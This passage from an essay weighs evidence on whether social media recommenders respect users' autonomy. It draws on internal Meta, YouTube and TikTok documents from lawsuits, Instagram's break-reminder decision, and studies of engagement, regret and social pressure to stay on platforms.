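Bonicalzi and colleagues give this objection some philosophical support. Autonomy may mean acting on motives one endorses or responding to good reasons, but neither account requires a person to have come up with the idea themselves. If a feed suggests a birdwatching group and the woman joins because she likes herons and wants company, she has acted autonomously in both senses. Psychologists have found that other people and small features of a situation constantly affect people's choices. If such influence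 ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

Bonicalzi and colleagues still think that recommenders can threaten autonomy, especially when they use manipulation or deception to override what people want.

One critic, writing for Tech Policy Press, replied to Clegg that the empowered user is a "myth" that assumes everybody is rational. That reply seems to accept Clegg's framing, in which users must be either capable or helpless. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous, which gives critics a better reply. If a woman spots a phishing email and deletes it, her autonomy is intact, but the sender has still tried to exploit her. A critic can therefore think that users are capable adults and still object to how a company treats them.

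Some users also want help limiting their use, as most participants did in the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues. An app that lets people set their own limits doesn't deny their agency, since they have chosen to be restricted.

### People who train their feeds

The best evidence for agency comes from people who work out how a recommender learns and change their behaviour in response. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 750 participants and a custom music player. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the system was learning about people's tastes in music. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the system relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened to each song.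 They told a control group neither.

The system worked the same way for everyone, but participants who thought it counted likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought it measured listening time. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't. They also skipped three more songs within five seconds and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to train the system faster. People over 35 and younger people both adapted, though in somewhat different ways.

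Cen and colleagues doubt that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on the player's dashboard, though the instructions had never said that the system tracked clicks there.

Nearly half the participants said they do similar things on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones, and some keep separate accounts for different moods. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to influence other people's feeds and resist the suppression of marginalised groups.

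People who deliberately train their feeds are clearly not passive, and defenders can cite them as evidence of agency. But the experiment doesn't establish that their efforts work on a real feed, where nobody tells them accurately what the system measures. Their behaviour also creates a problem for the argument from revealed preferences. If someone skips a song she loves because she is afraid of hearing fifty more like it, the skip is a misleading guide to what she enjoys. The more people act this way, the less safely a company can infer what people want from what they click.

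### Where the argument from choice is weakest

Kaley started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Defenders who trust adults to know their own interests don't usually say the same of a six-year-old. A child that age can't weigh free videos against the use of her data, and is unlikely to look for the setting that turns autoplay off.

YouTube's defence relied more on how little she watched than on her consent. Li said she had averaged 29 minutes a day over five years, and just over a minute a day on the short videos that play in an endless scroll. If those figures are right, they weaken the claim that YouTube harmed her, but they have no bearing on whether a child can consent. Goodrow accepted that children shouldn't lose sleep because of YouTube, and said the company had added timers and break reminders for that reason.

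Teenagers are a harder case, since they can make many decisions for themselves. Instagram's "take a break" feature prompts people to stop after they have scrolled for a while. Ortutay (2026), reporting on a trial in Oakland in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, writes that very few teenagers used it when they had to turn it on themselves. People are much more likely to use a feature that is already on than one they have to find, so the low use doesn't prove, as a defender of the platform might claim, that teenagers didn't want reminders. For the same reason, George Volichenko's team at Instagram had argued for turning the feature on automatically for younger teenagers. He testified that the team didn't get approval, because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Meta has since made the feature the default for teenagers. If most of them leave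 it on, that won't prove that they want it either, because they may just be keeping the setting Meta chose.

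## What internal documents show about how companies see users

Lawsuits in the United States have forced Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap to hand over internal emails, slides and chats, and leaks have added more. People tend to be franker with colleagues than in court, and the staff who wrote these documents never expected outsiders to read them. Critics quote the documents as proof that these companies think of people as objects.

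Advertisers and investors call users "eyeballs", but there is so far no sign that the companies' own staff do. If staff usually thought of users that way, one might expect them to use the word, as investors did in the late 1990s. In January 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a US campaign group that wants Congress to regulate the industry, searched newly unsealed exhibits from all four companies for damaging lines. *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) quotes no line containing the word, and neither does the group's later report on YouTube. Campaigners would hardly have left it out. Much of the record is still sealed or blacked out, so an example could yet turn up.

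### Money, minutes and pay

Meta's staff wrote a good deal about money and time. Slides dated 6 September 2018 and headed "Market Landscape Review: Teen Opportunity Cost and Lifetime Value" put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at "roughly $270 per teen". The phrase is ugly, but the calculation is routine. A bank that gives students a free railcard has also worked out what a student account will earn over the years. The slides show that somebody at Meta treated 13-year-olds as income in one presentation, but not that this person saw nothing else in them.

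In November 2018, Meta researchers wrote a report called "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones are the Best Ones and Other Learnings". They called young users "the best ones" because they had found that people who start young keep using the product for longer. Lawyers for four US states showed the report to a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026, at a trial over whether Meta designed its apps to hook children. According to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, the report examined use among children aged roughly 10 to 12, who were below Meta's minimum age and whom the company said it didn't want as users.

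The jury also saw a 2016 email that described the overall company goal as "teen time spent". In another email that year, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the top priority for the first half of 2017. Both emails are consistent with Zuckerberg's account that time was a major goal until sometime in 2017. But according to the Los Angeles Times (2023), the states' complaint alleges that Meta set goals for time spent while publicly denying it, and that Zuckerberg put this metric ahead of sending people fewer notifications.

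Meta denies that Instagram now works this way. In August 2026 one of its executives told a jury in Tennessee that Instagram doesn't optimise for time spent because doing so would make its adverts less lucrative, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). This may well be true, but the reason given is revenue, so it would give users little protection if longer sessions became more profitable.

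A target matters more than a phrase on a slide because people's pay can depend on it. Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and a consultant on Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021. He testified that he returned partly because of how people had treated his teenage daughter on the app (Michigan Public, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). He told the Oakland jury that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said (Ortutay, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, 2026).

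If Béjar is right about pay, the incentive affected everyone on a product team, whatever they felt about teenagers. Even an engineer who worried about them would have had to explain a drop in use at the next review.

Béjar called Meta "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it", but said it had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of suspected under-13s. He had found tens of thousands of them on Instagram in his own research. He also described emailing Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, about the gap between how much harm Meta reported and how much users described when asked. In a 2021 internal survey of 13- to 15-year-olds, 27% said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram within a single week, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm.

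Meta asked teenagers about their experience, which suggests that the company was not wholly indifferent to it. But according to Béjar, few people's bonuses depended on the answers.

Béjar has testified against Meta in three trials, though he left the company before many of the events in dispute. Meta tried to bar his testimony because he had deleted messages, but the judge refused. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told jurors there was "no dispute" that some users struggle, and argued that research showed no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and lower wellbeing.

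### Pushers, monsters and jokes

In the most quoted exchange, from 10 September 2020, senior Meta researcher Shayli Jimenez wrote "IG is a drug", and a colleague replied, "We're basically pushers." Jimenez later testified that the comments were sarcastic (Katzenberger, 2025, *‘We’re basically pushers’*).

The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* has a longer version, which is harder to read as entirely a joke. It includes a worry that people were bingeing on Instagram until they "can't feel reward anymore", and a complaint that "top down directives" were all about getting people to come back. The tone is closer to alarm about users than to contempt for them, and if anyone comes off badly, it is management.

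Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician and expert witness for the plaintiffs, quotes Meta employees who discussed "creating a world of addicted monsters" (*Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis*, 2025). He takes this as a sign that the company was concerned about problematic use. The phrase doesn't sound indifferent, but it is too short to show whether its author was objecting to a plan or joking about one.

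Meta's researchers also recorded what teenagers said about themselves. "Teen Mental Health: Creatures of Habit", a 2019 study, reported that teenagers "can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to". After a survey of about 2,500 users aged 13 to 17, Meta's wellbeing lead, Shruti Bhutada, told colleagues that young people knew Instagram could be bad for their mental health but felt compelled to use it for fear of missing out. These researchers paid close attention to users' experience. Their findings are mainly evidence of what Meta knew, which makes its later choices harder to excuse.

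Meta may have told the public less than it knew. According to a brief by the plaintiffs, its researchers found "mild" problematic use in 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems in 3.1%, but the company published only the 3.1%, as an upper bound. According to the same brief, Zuckerberg pointed out that 3% of billions of users would still be millions of people, though he may have been worried about those people or about the headlines. Instagram chief Mosseri disputes that anyone can be clinically addicted to social media, according to PBS's *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*.

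A September 2021 TikTok paper on digital wellbeing said in a single sentence that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that users needed better tools to manage their time. TikTok had a commercial reason to provide such tools, having learned that people were most deterred from using the app by the belief that it was addictive. The paper is a poor example of contempt, since it supported doing something about the problem and presented this as good for business.

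Other TikTok documents show that staff recognised that compulsive use interfered with sleep, schoolwork and time with loved ones, and a 2021 presentation described an "arms race for attention", according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). In documents covered by Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, staff wrote that the app's design reduces users' agency and has a "slot machine effect". In response to the 2024 disclosures, TikTok accused the state that sued it of cherry-picking quotations and taking old documents out of context.

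The YouTube line that critics quote most dates from 7 June 2012, when a Google employee wrote, "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction." According to Creator Handbook's *Leaked YouTube docs reveal internal talk of viewer addiction*, a YouTube executive accepted that the message was real but said it concerned a separate app for making videos. The campaigners labelled the exhibit "iOS Creator App Review Notes", which supports that account. The line is therefore weak evidence about YouTube's main service, though the executive's account doesn't explain the goal of addicting viewers. People in the trade often use "addictive" as praise, which may be all the employee meant.

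In a 2016 memo, Andrew Bosworth, then a Facebook vice-president, wrote at length about what the company was for. He argued that Facebook connects people and that this justified its tactics for growth, including what he called "questionable contact importing practices" (Engadget, *Leaked Facebook memo*, 2018). He wrote "And still we connect people" after acknowledging that doing so might cost a life "by exposing someone to bullies" and that someone might die in a terrorist attack planned with Facebook's tools.

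When the memo leaked in 2018, Bosworth said he hadn't meant it literally, according to The Ringer's *The leaks coming out of Facebook underscore a deeper problem* (2018), and Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. Read literally, the memo is much more serious than the jokes about drugs. Bosworth recognised that users have lives, since he also imagined Facebook saving someone on the brink of suicide, but he wrote as though a death could be acceptable for the sake of connecting everyone else. That is close to using people merely as a means, even if the end was not money.

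Facebook said that the 2017 document about insecure teenagers came from an Australian researcher's analysis, which was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It said that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and had not gone through the company's usual review, and that nobody had used it to target adverts. If so, the document shows what somebody at Facebook thought would appeal to an advertiser. That person had to recognise that fourteen-year-olds have feelings to present those feelings as an opportunity, so this is closer to objectification than to dehumanisation.

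### Who chose the quotations

Plaintiffs' lawyers and campaigners selected nearly all of these quotations. Katzenberger notes that most of the documents cited in one 5,807-page court filing were not included in full, and that those included were excerpts from longer conversations or had redactions. Meta complained of "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Such complaints are sometimes justified, though companies being sued can be expected to make them.

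In one expert report for the plaintiffs, a communications professor quoted a TikTok document as reading, "We give spinach to kids in China and opium to kids in America." The quotation would be very damaging if a TikTok employee had written it to describe company policy, but TikTok replied that the document had only cited other people who made this claim, which the company called false. Katzenberger found that Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and a critic of the industry, had made much the same comparison on American television in November 2022.

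YouTube slides from April 2018 also seem to have been misread. Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026) presents them as YouTube's own researchers calling features such as autoplay "tricks". But the slides were a literature review, and the group's earlier list includes the preceding sentence: "Researchers feel that YT is built with the intention of being addictive." The staff were probably summarising what other people had written.

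Both sides in Oakland used the same survey. The states emphasised that one in five teenagers said they felt worse after using Meta's apps, while Meta emphasised that 41% felt positively. Earlier disclosures also gave an incomplete picture. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes reporters' coverage of 19 leaked Meta studies in 2021 as broad but not comprehensive.

Some TikTok material became public by accident when journalists at Kentucky Public Radio copied and pasted blacked-out parts of a complaint by Kentucky officials and recovered the text. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes most of the recovered text as summaries of internal studies and messages. A summary in a legal complaint is weaker evidence than the study itself, because the lawyers who wrote it were trying to win the case.

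But the companies have also had a hand in what survives and who sees it:

- A former Instagram data scientist, George Volichenko, testified that Meta staff routinely marked documents as confidential legal advice if they "wouldn't want the public to see" them. Meta's lawyers say the company did nothing wrong.
- After the 2021 leak, Instagram moved its sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and let fewer employees see it.
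- James Beser, who ran YouTube's products for children, testified that his team had kept its chat history switched off. He said junior staff had been taking old messages out of context.
- Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

The public record therefore probably lacks some context that would help the companies and some documents that would hurt them. Outsiders can't tell which gap is larger. Because the record is incomplete, it would also be rash to conclude much from the absence of the word "eyeballs".

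### When staff warned of harm

A decision can reveal more about how a company sees users than crude language or a metric can, provided that the people who made the decision knew users might be harmed and had an alternative. Crude language is evidence of how someone talked on one occasion, and a metric of what the company rewards.

In 2019, Instagram staff warned that cosmetic-surgery filters were "overwhelmingly used by teen girls" and risked encouraging body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people become preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. Instagram temporarily banned the filters. John Hegeman, a Meta executive, then objected that a blanket ban on effects beyond what make-up can do would limit the company's ability "to be competitive in Asian markets, including India". According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, replied that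 he agreed but would probably frame it differently.

Zuckerberg later defended allowing the filters by saying that removing them would be paternalistic. In the part of his email that the campaigners quote, Hegeman argues from competition, not from respect for people's choices. Both men may have sincerely held both views, but if the email is representative, the company brought the filters back at least partly because of competition.

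The evidence about YouTube's decisions is weaker than the campaigners suggest. In a September 2021 plan for digital wellbeing, someone wrote that YouTube had looked into helping people who watch late at night to fall asleep, but that it "wasn't as high a ROI" (return on investment) as other projects. The Tech Oversight Project concludes that YouTube didn't find children's sleep profitable enough, but the other projects may also have been meant to help users, and the return may not have been money.

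Another comment in the same set of slides is more revealing. Someone asked how YouTube was measuring wellbeing, and the answer was: "we're not?"

### The break reminder

The best-documented decision concerns Instagram's Take a Break reminder, which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced in a blog post on 7 December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress about social media and young people. He wrote that in early tests more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on, but he didn't say how few had set it. In court he agreed that Meta had never disclosed how many had, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

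Volichenko joined Instagram's mental wellbeing team in April 2022, and one of his first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used a feature that suggested breaks. The feature proposed a ten-minute pause once a session passed a set length, but only to people who had turned it on (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* gives later figures from internal documents, including some for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night.

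| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Teenagers who kept the reminder on after setting it | Mosseri's blog post |
| Less than 0.165% | Teenage users who turned it on and then took the break | Volichenko's team, in Stanciuc |
| 0.2% | Use of the reminder in a later review | Volichenko's testimony, in Stanciuc |
| 1.8% | Adoption of Take a Break | Internal documents, in SBS |
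| 8.7% | Adoption of Quiet Mode | Internal documents, in SBS |

The three low figures for Take a Break probably differ because staff counted different things at different times. Even at the highest figure, 1.8%, only 1,800 of 100,000 teenagers would have set the reminder, and if 90% of those kept it, 1,620 would still have it. A parent who read only the blog post could easily have thought that most teenagers had it.

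According to MLex (2026), Volichenko's team thought it unrealistic to ask Instagram to make the reminder automatic for all teenagers. The team narrowed the proposal to the youngest users, those joining at 13, and still didn't get approval.

Volichenko testified that there was "a lot of fear" of large declines in core metrics, which measure how long and how often people use Instagram. If those metrics fell, several levels of managers would have had to explain to their superiors why they were "kind of tanking these metrics". A manager could have dreaded that conversation without disliking teenagers or thinking of them as things, and even while believing the reminder was a good idea. That would fit Béjar's account of how Meta judged its staff.

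SBS, using a report by the news agency AFP, says the rejected default was for Quiet Mode. The proposal may have covered both Quiet Mode and Take a Break, since MLex says the team pressed for defaults on tools "such as" Take a Break.

When Volichenko raised the low uptake with his manager, the manager told him not to worry too much, because the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Volichenko left in early 2023, after about 11 months. His account needs some support from other evidence because he was describing other people's reasons and had left unhappy. Meta's lawyer established that he had rarely stayed at any company for more than two years, but this has little bearing on whether leadership rejected the proposal.

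Documents from 2023 support him on the main point. In one, described by MLex (2026), staff wrote that Instagram relied mainly on tools people had to turn on themselves "due to constraints to minimize harm to the ecosystem", and that this had not reduced problematic use. "Ecosystem" presumably means the activity that the core metrics track. In another, staff wrote that Instagram had set "a high bar" for which users it told about the tools and how often, with long gaps between prompts. Only 33% of teenagers had heard of Take a Break, one of these tools.

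Mosseri told the jury instead that uptake was low because "most teens didn't want it", and that Instagram had gone ahead anyway (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). But Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged that the company knew fewer people would use the feature if it was off by default. Mosseri also objected to being judged on one feature out of many, saying that there are "no silver bullets" and that Meta has to do many things that add up. This is a fair point about Meta's overall record, but it doesn't explain why the company refused to make the reminder automatic for new 13-year-olds.

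A better defence is that nobody had shown that an automatic reminder would help teenagers. Béjar called Take a Break "designed to fail", partly because people could dismiss it with a tap, and they could have dismissed an automatic reminder just as easily. But the managers apparently turned the proposal down because they expected it to reduce use enough to damage their metrics, even though the feature's purpose was to reduce excessive use.

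In July 2023 the wellbeing team prepared slides on teenagers' safety for Mosseri and Max Eulenstein, Instagram's head of product. Data in the slides showed that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the rate of adults, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the rate. Company lawyers began removing such figures. They also changed a line about teenagers and parents being "worried" about social media to say they "care deeply" about it.

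One team member wrote in a chat, "Shoot, she's tearing apart some of our strongest slides." Another guessed that the lawyers didn't want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. Mosseri said in court that this was news to him, and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Fogu said the team had moved the data to later slides, and that "worried" and "caring deeply" meant the same thing.

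The chat makes it hard to attribute a single view of users to Meta, because the designers wanted their bosses to know what teenagers were seeing, while the lawyers were concerned about what might come before a court. Fogu testified that the meeting went ahead and led to Teen Accounts, which turned the break reminder on by default in September 2024. The states' lawyer pointed out that the states had already sued by then.

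## Whether engagement measures what people want

Instagram's managers turned down an automatic break reminder because they expected it to lower their core metrics. This was reasonable if those metrics were a good guide to what teenagers wanted, since a fall would then have meant that teenagers were getting less of something they valued. Zuckerberg's defence of Meta depends on much the same assumption. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways and found it much more accurate for some uses of these services than for others.

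### A bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. The host would probably have been right if the bowl had contained salad.

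In their mathematical model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for what the impulsive self is likely to do. Four numbers describe a session:

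- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- *W* is what the user would get from spending the same time on something else
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more
- *p* is the chance that an item is moreish enough for the impulsive self to carry on

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then the user would like to leave, but the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. Therefore:

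**session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

Suppose the woman on the bus values a post at 1.5 and looking out of the window at 1, and q is 0.9. The company then makes its posts more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Chance that an item is moreish (p) | Posts viewed | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
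| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a typical visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. The company would see her sessions get 40% longer and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

The company could also have got her to view 14 posts by keeping her reflective self interested for longer, with p at 0 and q at about 0.93. This feed would be worth 7 to her and the other is worth 1, but an A/B test that measures only session length would show no difference between them.

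Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do. Moreish posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v starts at 1.5 and rises by half of any increase in p. As p increases, the value of a session to the woman rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then falls to zero when p is just over 0.9, where her sessions are longest, at nearly 20 posts. Longer sessions therefore indicate more value to her only until p reaches about 0.55, and the company can't tell from session lengths where this changes.

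The model proves that this can happen but not that it happens often. It also includes a value judgement, because it counts only what the reflective self gains. Someone who thinks guilty pleasures also count would say that the woman gained something from the last four posts.

Lerman expects the problem to be common because quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements. They are more frequent and vary less between people, so a system trained to predict behaviour will tend to learn them best.

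### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what people said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order and, for each tweet, said whether they wanted to see others like it.

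They rated the ranked tweets higher, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). If you picked one tweet at random from each feed, the ranked one would have the higher rating roughly 52 times in 100. Among political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower, so the ranked one would have the higher rating only about 45 times in 100.

In Twitter's own experiments, people stayed on the site longer with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Time spent and users' ratings therefore both favour the ranked feed overall, though the ratings favour it only slightly. The problem is mostly with political tweets. Those chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and they also made readers angrier. This is what one would expect from a ranking formula that rewards predicted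 replies whether or not they are friendly.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets one by one isn't much like scrolling. Twitter's recommendations had also influenced whom people followed, so the chronological feed only partly reflected their own choices.

### Use that people would cut in advance

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much of their screen time people wouldn't choose in advance. The estimate comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, in which most of those offered screen-time limits set some for themselves. The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their screen time over three weeks. These participants cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, their screen time was still 12 minutes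 a day lower than the control group's, which suggests that part of people's screen time on any given day is habit from earlier days.

Allcott and colleagues use both treatments and an economic model to estimate that people would spend 31% less time on social media, a drop of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. On this estimate, time spent is a biased measure of what people want, but it still has some value because more than two thirds of that time would remain. The bias varies widely between people. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

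The 31% estimate is for volunteers who answered Facebook adverts, and its definition of "social media" includes YouTube and web browsers. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. But the estimate rises when they reweight the sample to resemble the American population, and the experiment took place before short videos became so common in feeds.

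Studies of regret help show which parts of their time online people would give up. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used 34,000 phone screenshots to identify what people did in each session. They regretted viewing recommended posts and comment threads most, posts from accounts they followed somewhat less, and messaging and searching least. This supplies some of the evidence missing from Brown's argument that recommenders draw people away from desires they endorse. But it doesn't prove that the recommendations are at fault. People may turn to recommended videos when they are tired or avoiding something, and might have regretted that time however they had spent it.

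*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that regret depended less on session length alone than on the gap between what people had meant to do and what they did. Regret was also higher at night, even after the researchers allowed for session length. Platforms can record when a session takes place, but they usually have to guess what the user intended.

### Students who would rather nobody had the app

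People with perfect self-control could still spend hours on a service they wished had never existed. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this among more than 1,000 American college students.

They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To make the answers honest, the researchers said that they would later draw a payment at random for some students, who would get the offer only if their answers implied that they would take it. A student who asked for too much could miss a deal she would have liked, and one who asked for too little could end up with a deal she didn't want. The researchers then changed the question so that other students would leave as well:

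| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| The student, while others are asked to do the same | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| Every participant on campus (answers from users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Every participant on campus (answers from users and non-users) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

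Students who use TikTok would on average ask for $55 to give it up for a month, which is the usual measure of what it is worth to them. But the same students would on average pay $24 to be rid of it if everyone else was rid of it too. Much of the $55 is compensation for being left out while others stay. Of the users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said that they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5% of the students would have preferred a world without the Maps app, so they weren't simply complaining about their phones.

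Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. A good answer is that each of them would lose by leaving while their friends stayed. This has nothing to do with impulse, since a student could spend a week considering whether to leave Instagram and still rightly decide to stay. A company could never discover her reason by studying her clicks more closely, because she makes all of them while her friends are on the app.

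Users vary a good deal around these averages. Only 46% of Instagram's users put a negative value on having it on campus. The answers about TikTok also depend on the question: 60% of its users put a negative value on it for those four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Someone can want a month's break with their friends without wanting the app abolished, but the smaller figure suggests that the trap is less widespread. Students may also worry more about missing out than older people do. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises shared breaks from social media, and they disclose this commercial interest.

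### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook once tried to replace time spent with a measure closer to what people value. Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (January 2018) that the feed would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank these higher. Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other. Clegg later used the change as an example of Facebook accepting losses for its users' sake.

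*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, used leaked documents to report how the company had measured "meaningful" interactions. A like earned one point. A reaction such as a heart or an angry face earned five, as did sharing a post without comment. A significant comment or a message earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

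In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour posts that drew comments, which it took as a sign of worthwhile conversation. This was reasonable, since people write long comments when a friend has a baby, but they also write them when they are furious. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post on things that white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled to get noticed. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint and warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the change had led them to increase the share of their posts that were negative from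 half to 80%. The number of comments may have been a fair sign of worthwhile conversation until publishers and politicians began writing posts to attract them.

In tests that August, the change had slowed a steep fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. The change also gave people more posts from those close to them, which they found more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

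The documents also complicate Clegg's account of a sacrifice. Comments, likes and shares had been falling throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. In 2020 a team proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of shares, because the boost helped spread false and divisive material. According to the team leader's memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI, or meaningful social interactions, to make the feed better for people, but a material drop in it could now stop a change with the same aim.

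Responding for Facebook in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotations and attributing false motives to the company, and said that research on social media and well-being was far from settled. A spokesperson argued in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. These claims could all be true and still not explain why users thought their feeds had got worse. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, came close to agreeing with the company's critics when he told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

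### What people would miss

Defenders have good evidence that most people get something they value. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) asked 19,923 American users how much money they would accept to give up a platform for a month. The averages ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. People who spent more time on a platform also valued it more, as Zuckerberg's assumption predicts.

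However, this compares different people. Keen cooks spend more time in the kitchen than people who hate cooking, but that doesn't mean they would enjoy being kept there for another hour. To defend a feature like autoplay, a company needs to know whether the extra minutes are worth something to the person who spends them. Aral and colleagues also asked people to leave while everyone else stayed, so they couldn't have detected the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found. The dollar values are also rough. Instagram was worth $91 a month in this study and about half as much to the students.

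Even researchers who study overuse don't conclude that social media does more harm than good. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefits of a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. In their survey, most people felt their phones made their lives better, and 19% said worse.

Choosing posts that people like better is also surprisingly hard. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, and followed them for up to six months. The alternatives promoted content such as constructive posts, reliable news and views that might appeal to both political parties. On average, people given the alternatives reported slightly worse experiences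 and no change in well-being. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. These results count against the assumption that anything would be better than engagement ranking. But none of the five alternatives ranked posts by what each person had said they wanted, so the experiment mostly compared the platforms' choices with the researchers' ideas of what is good for people.

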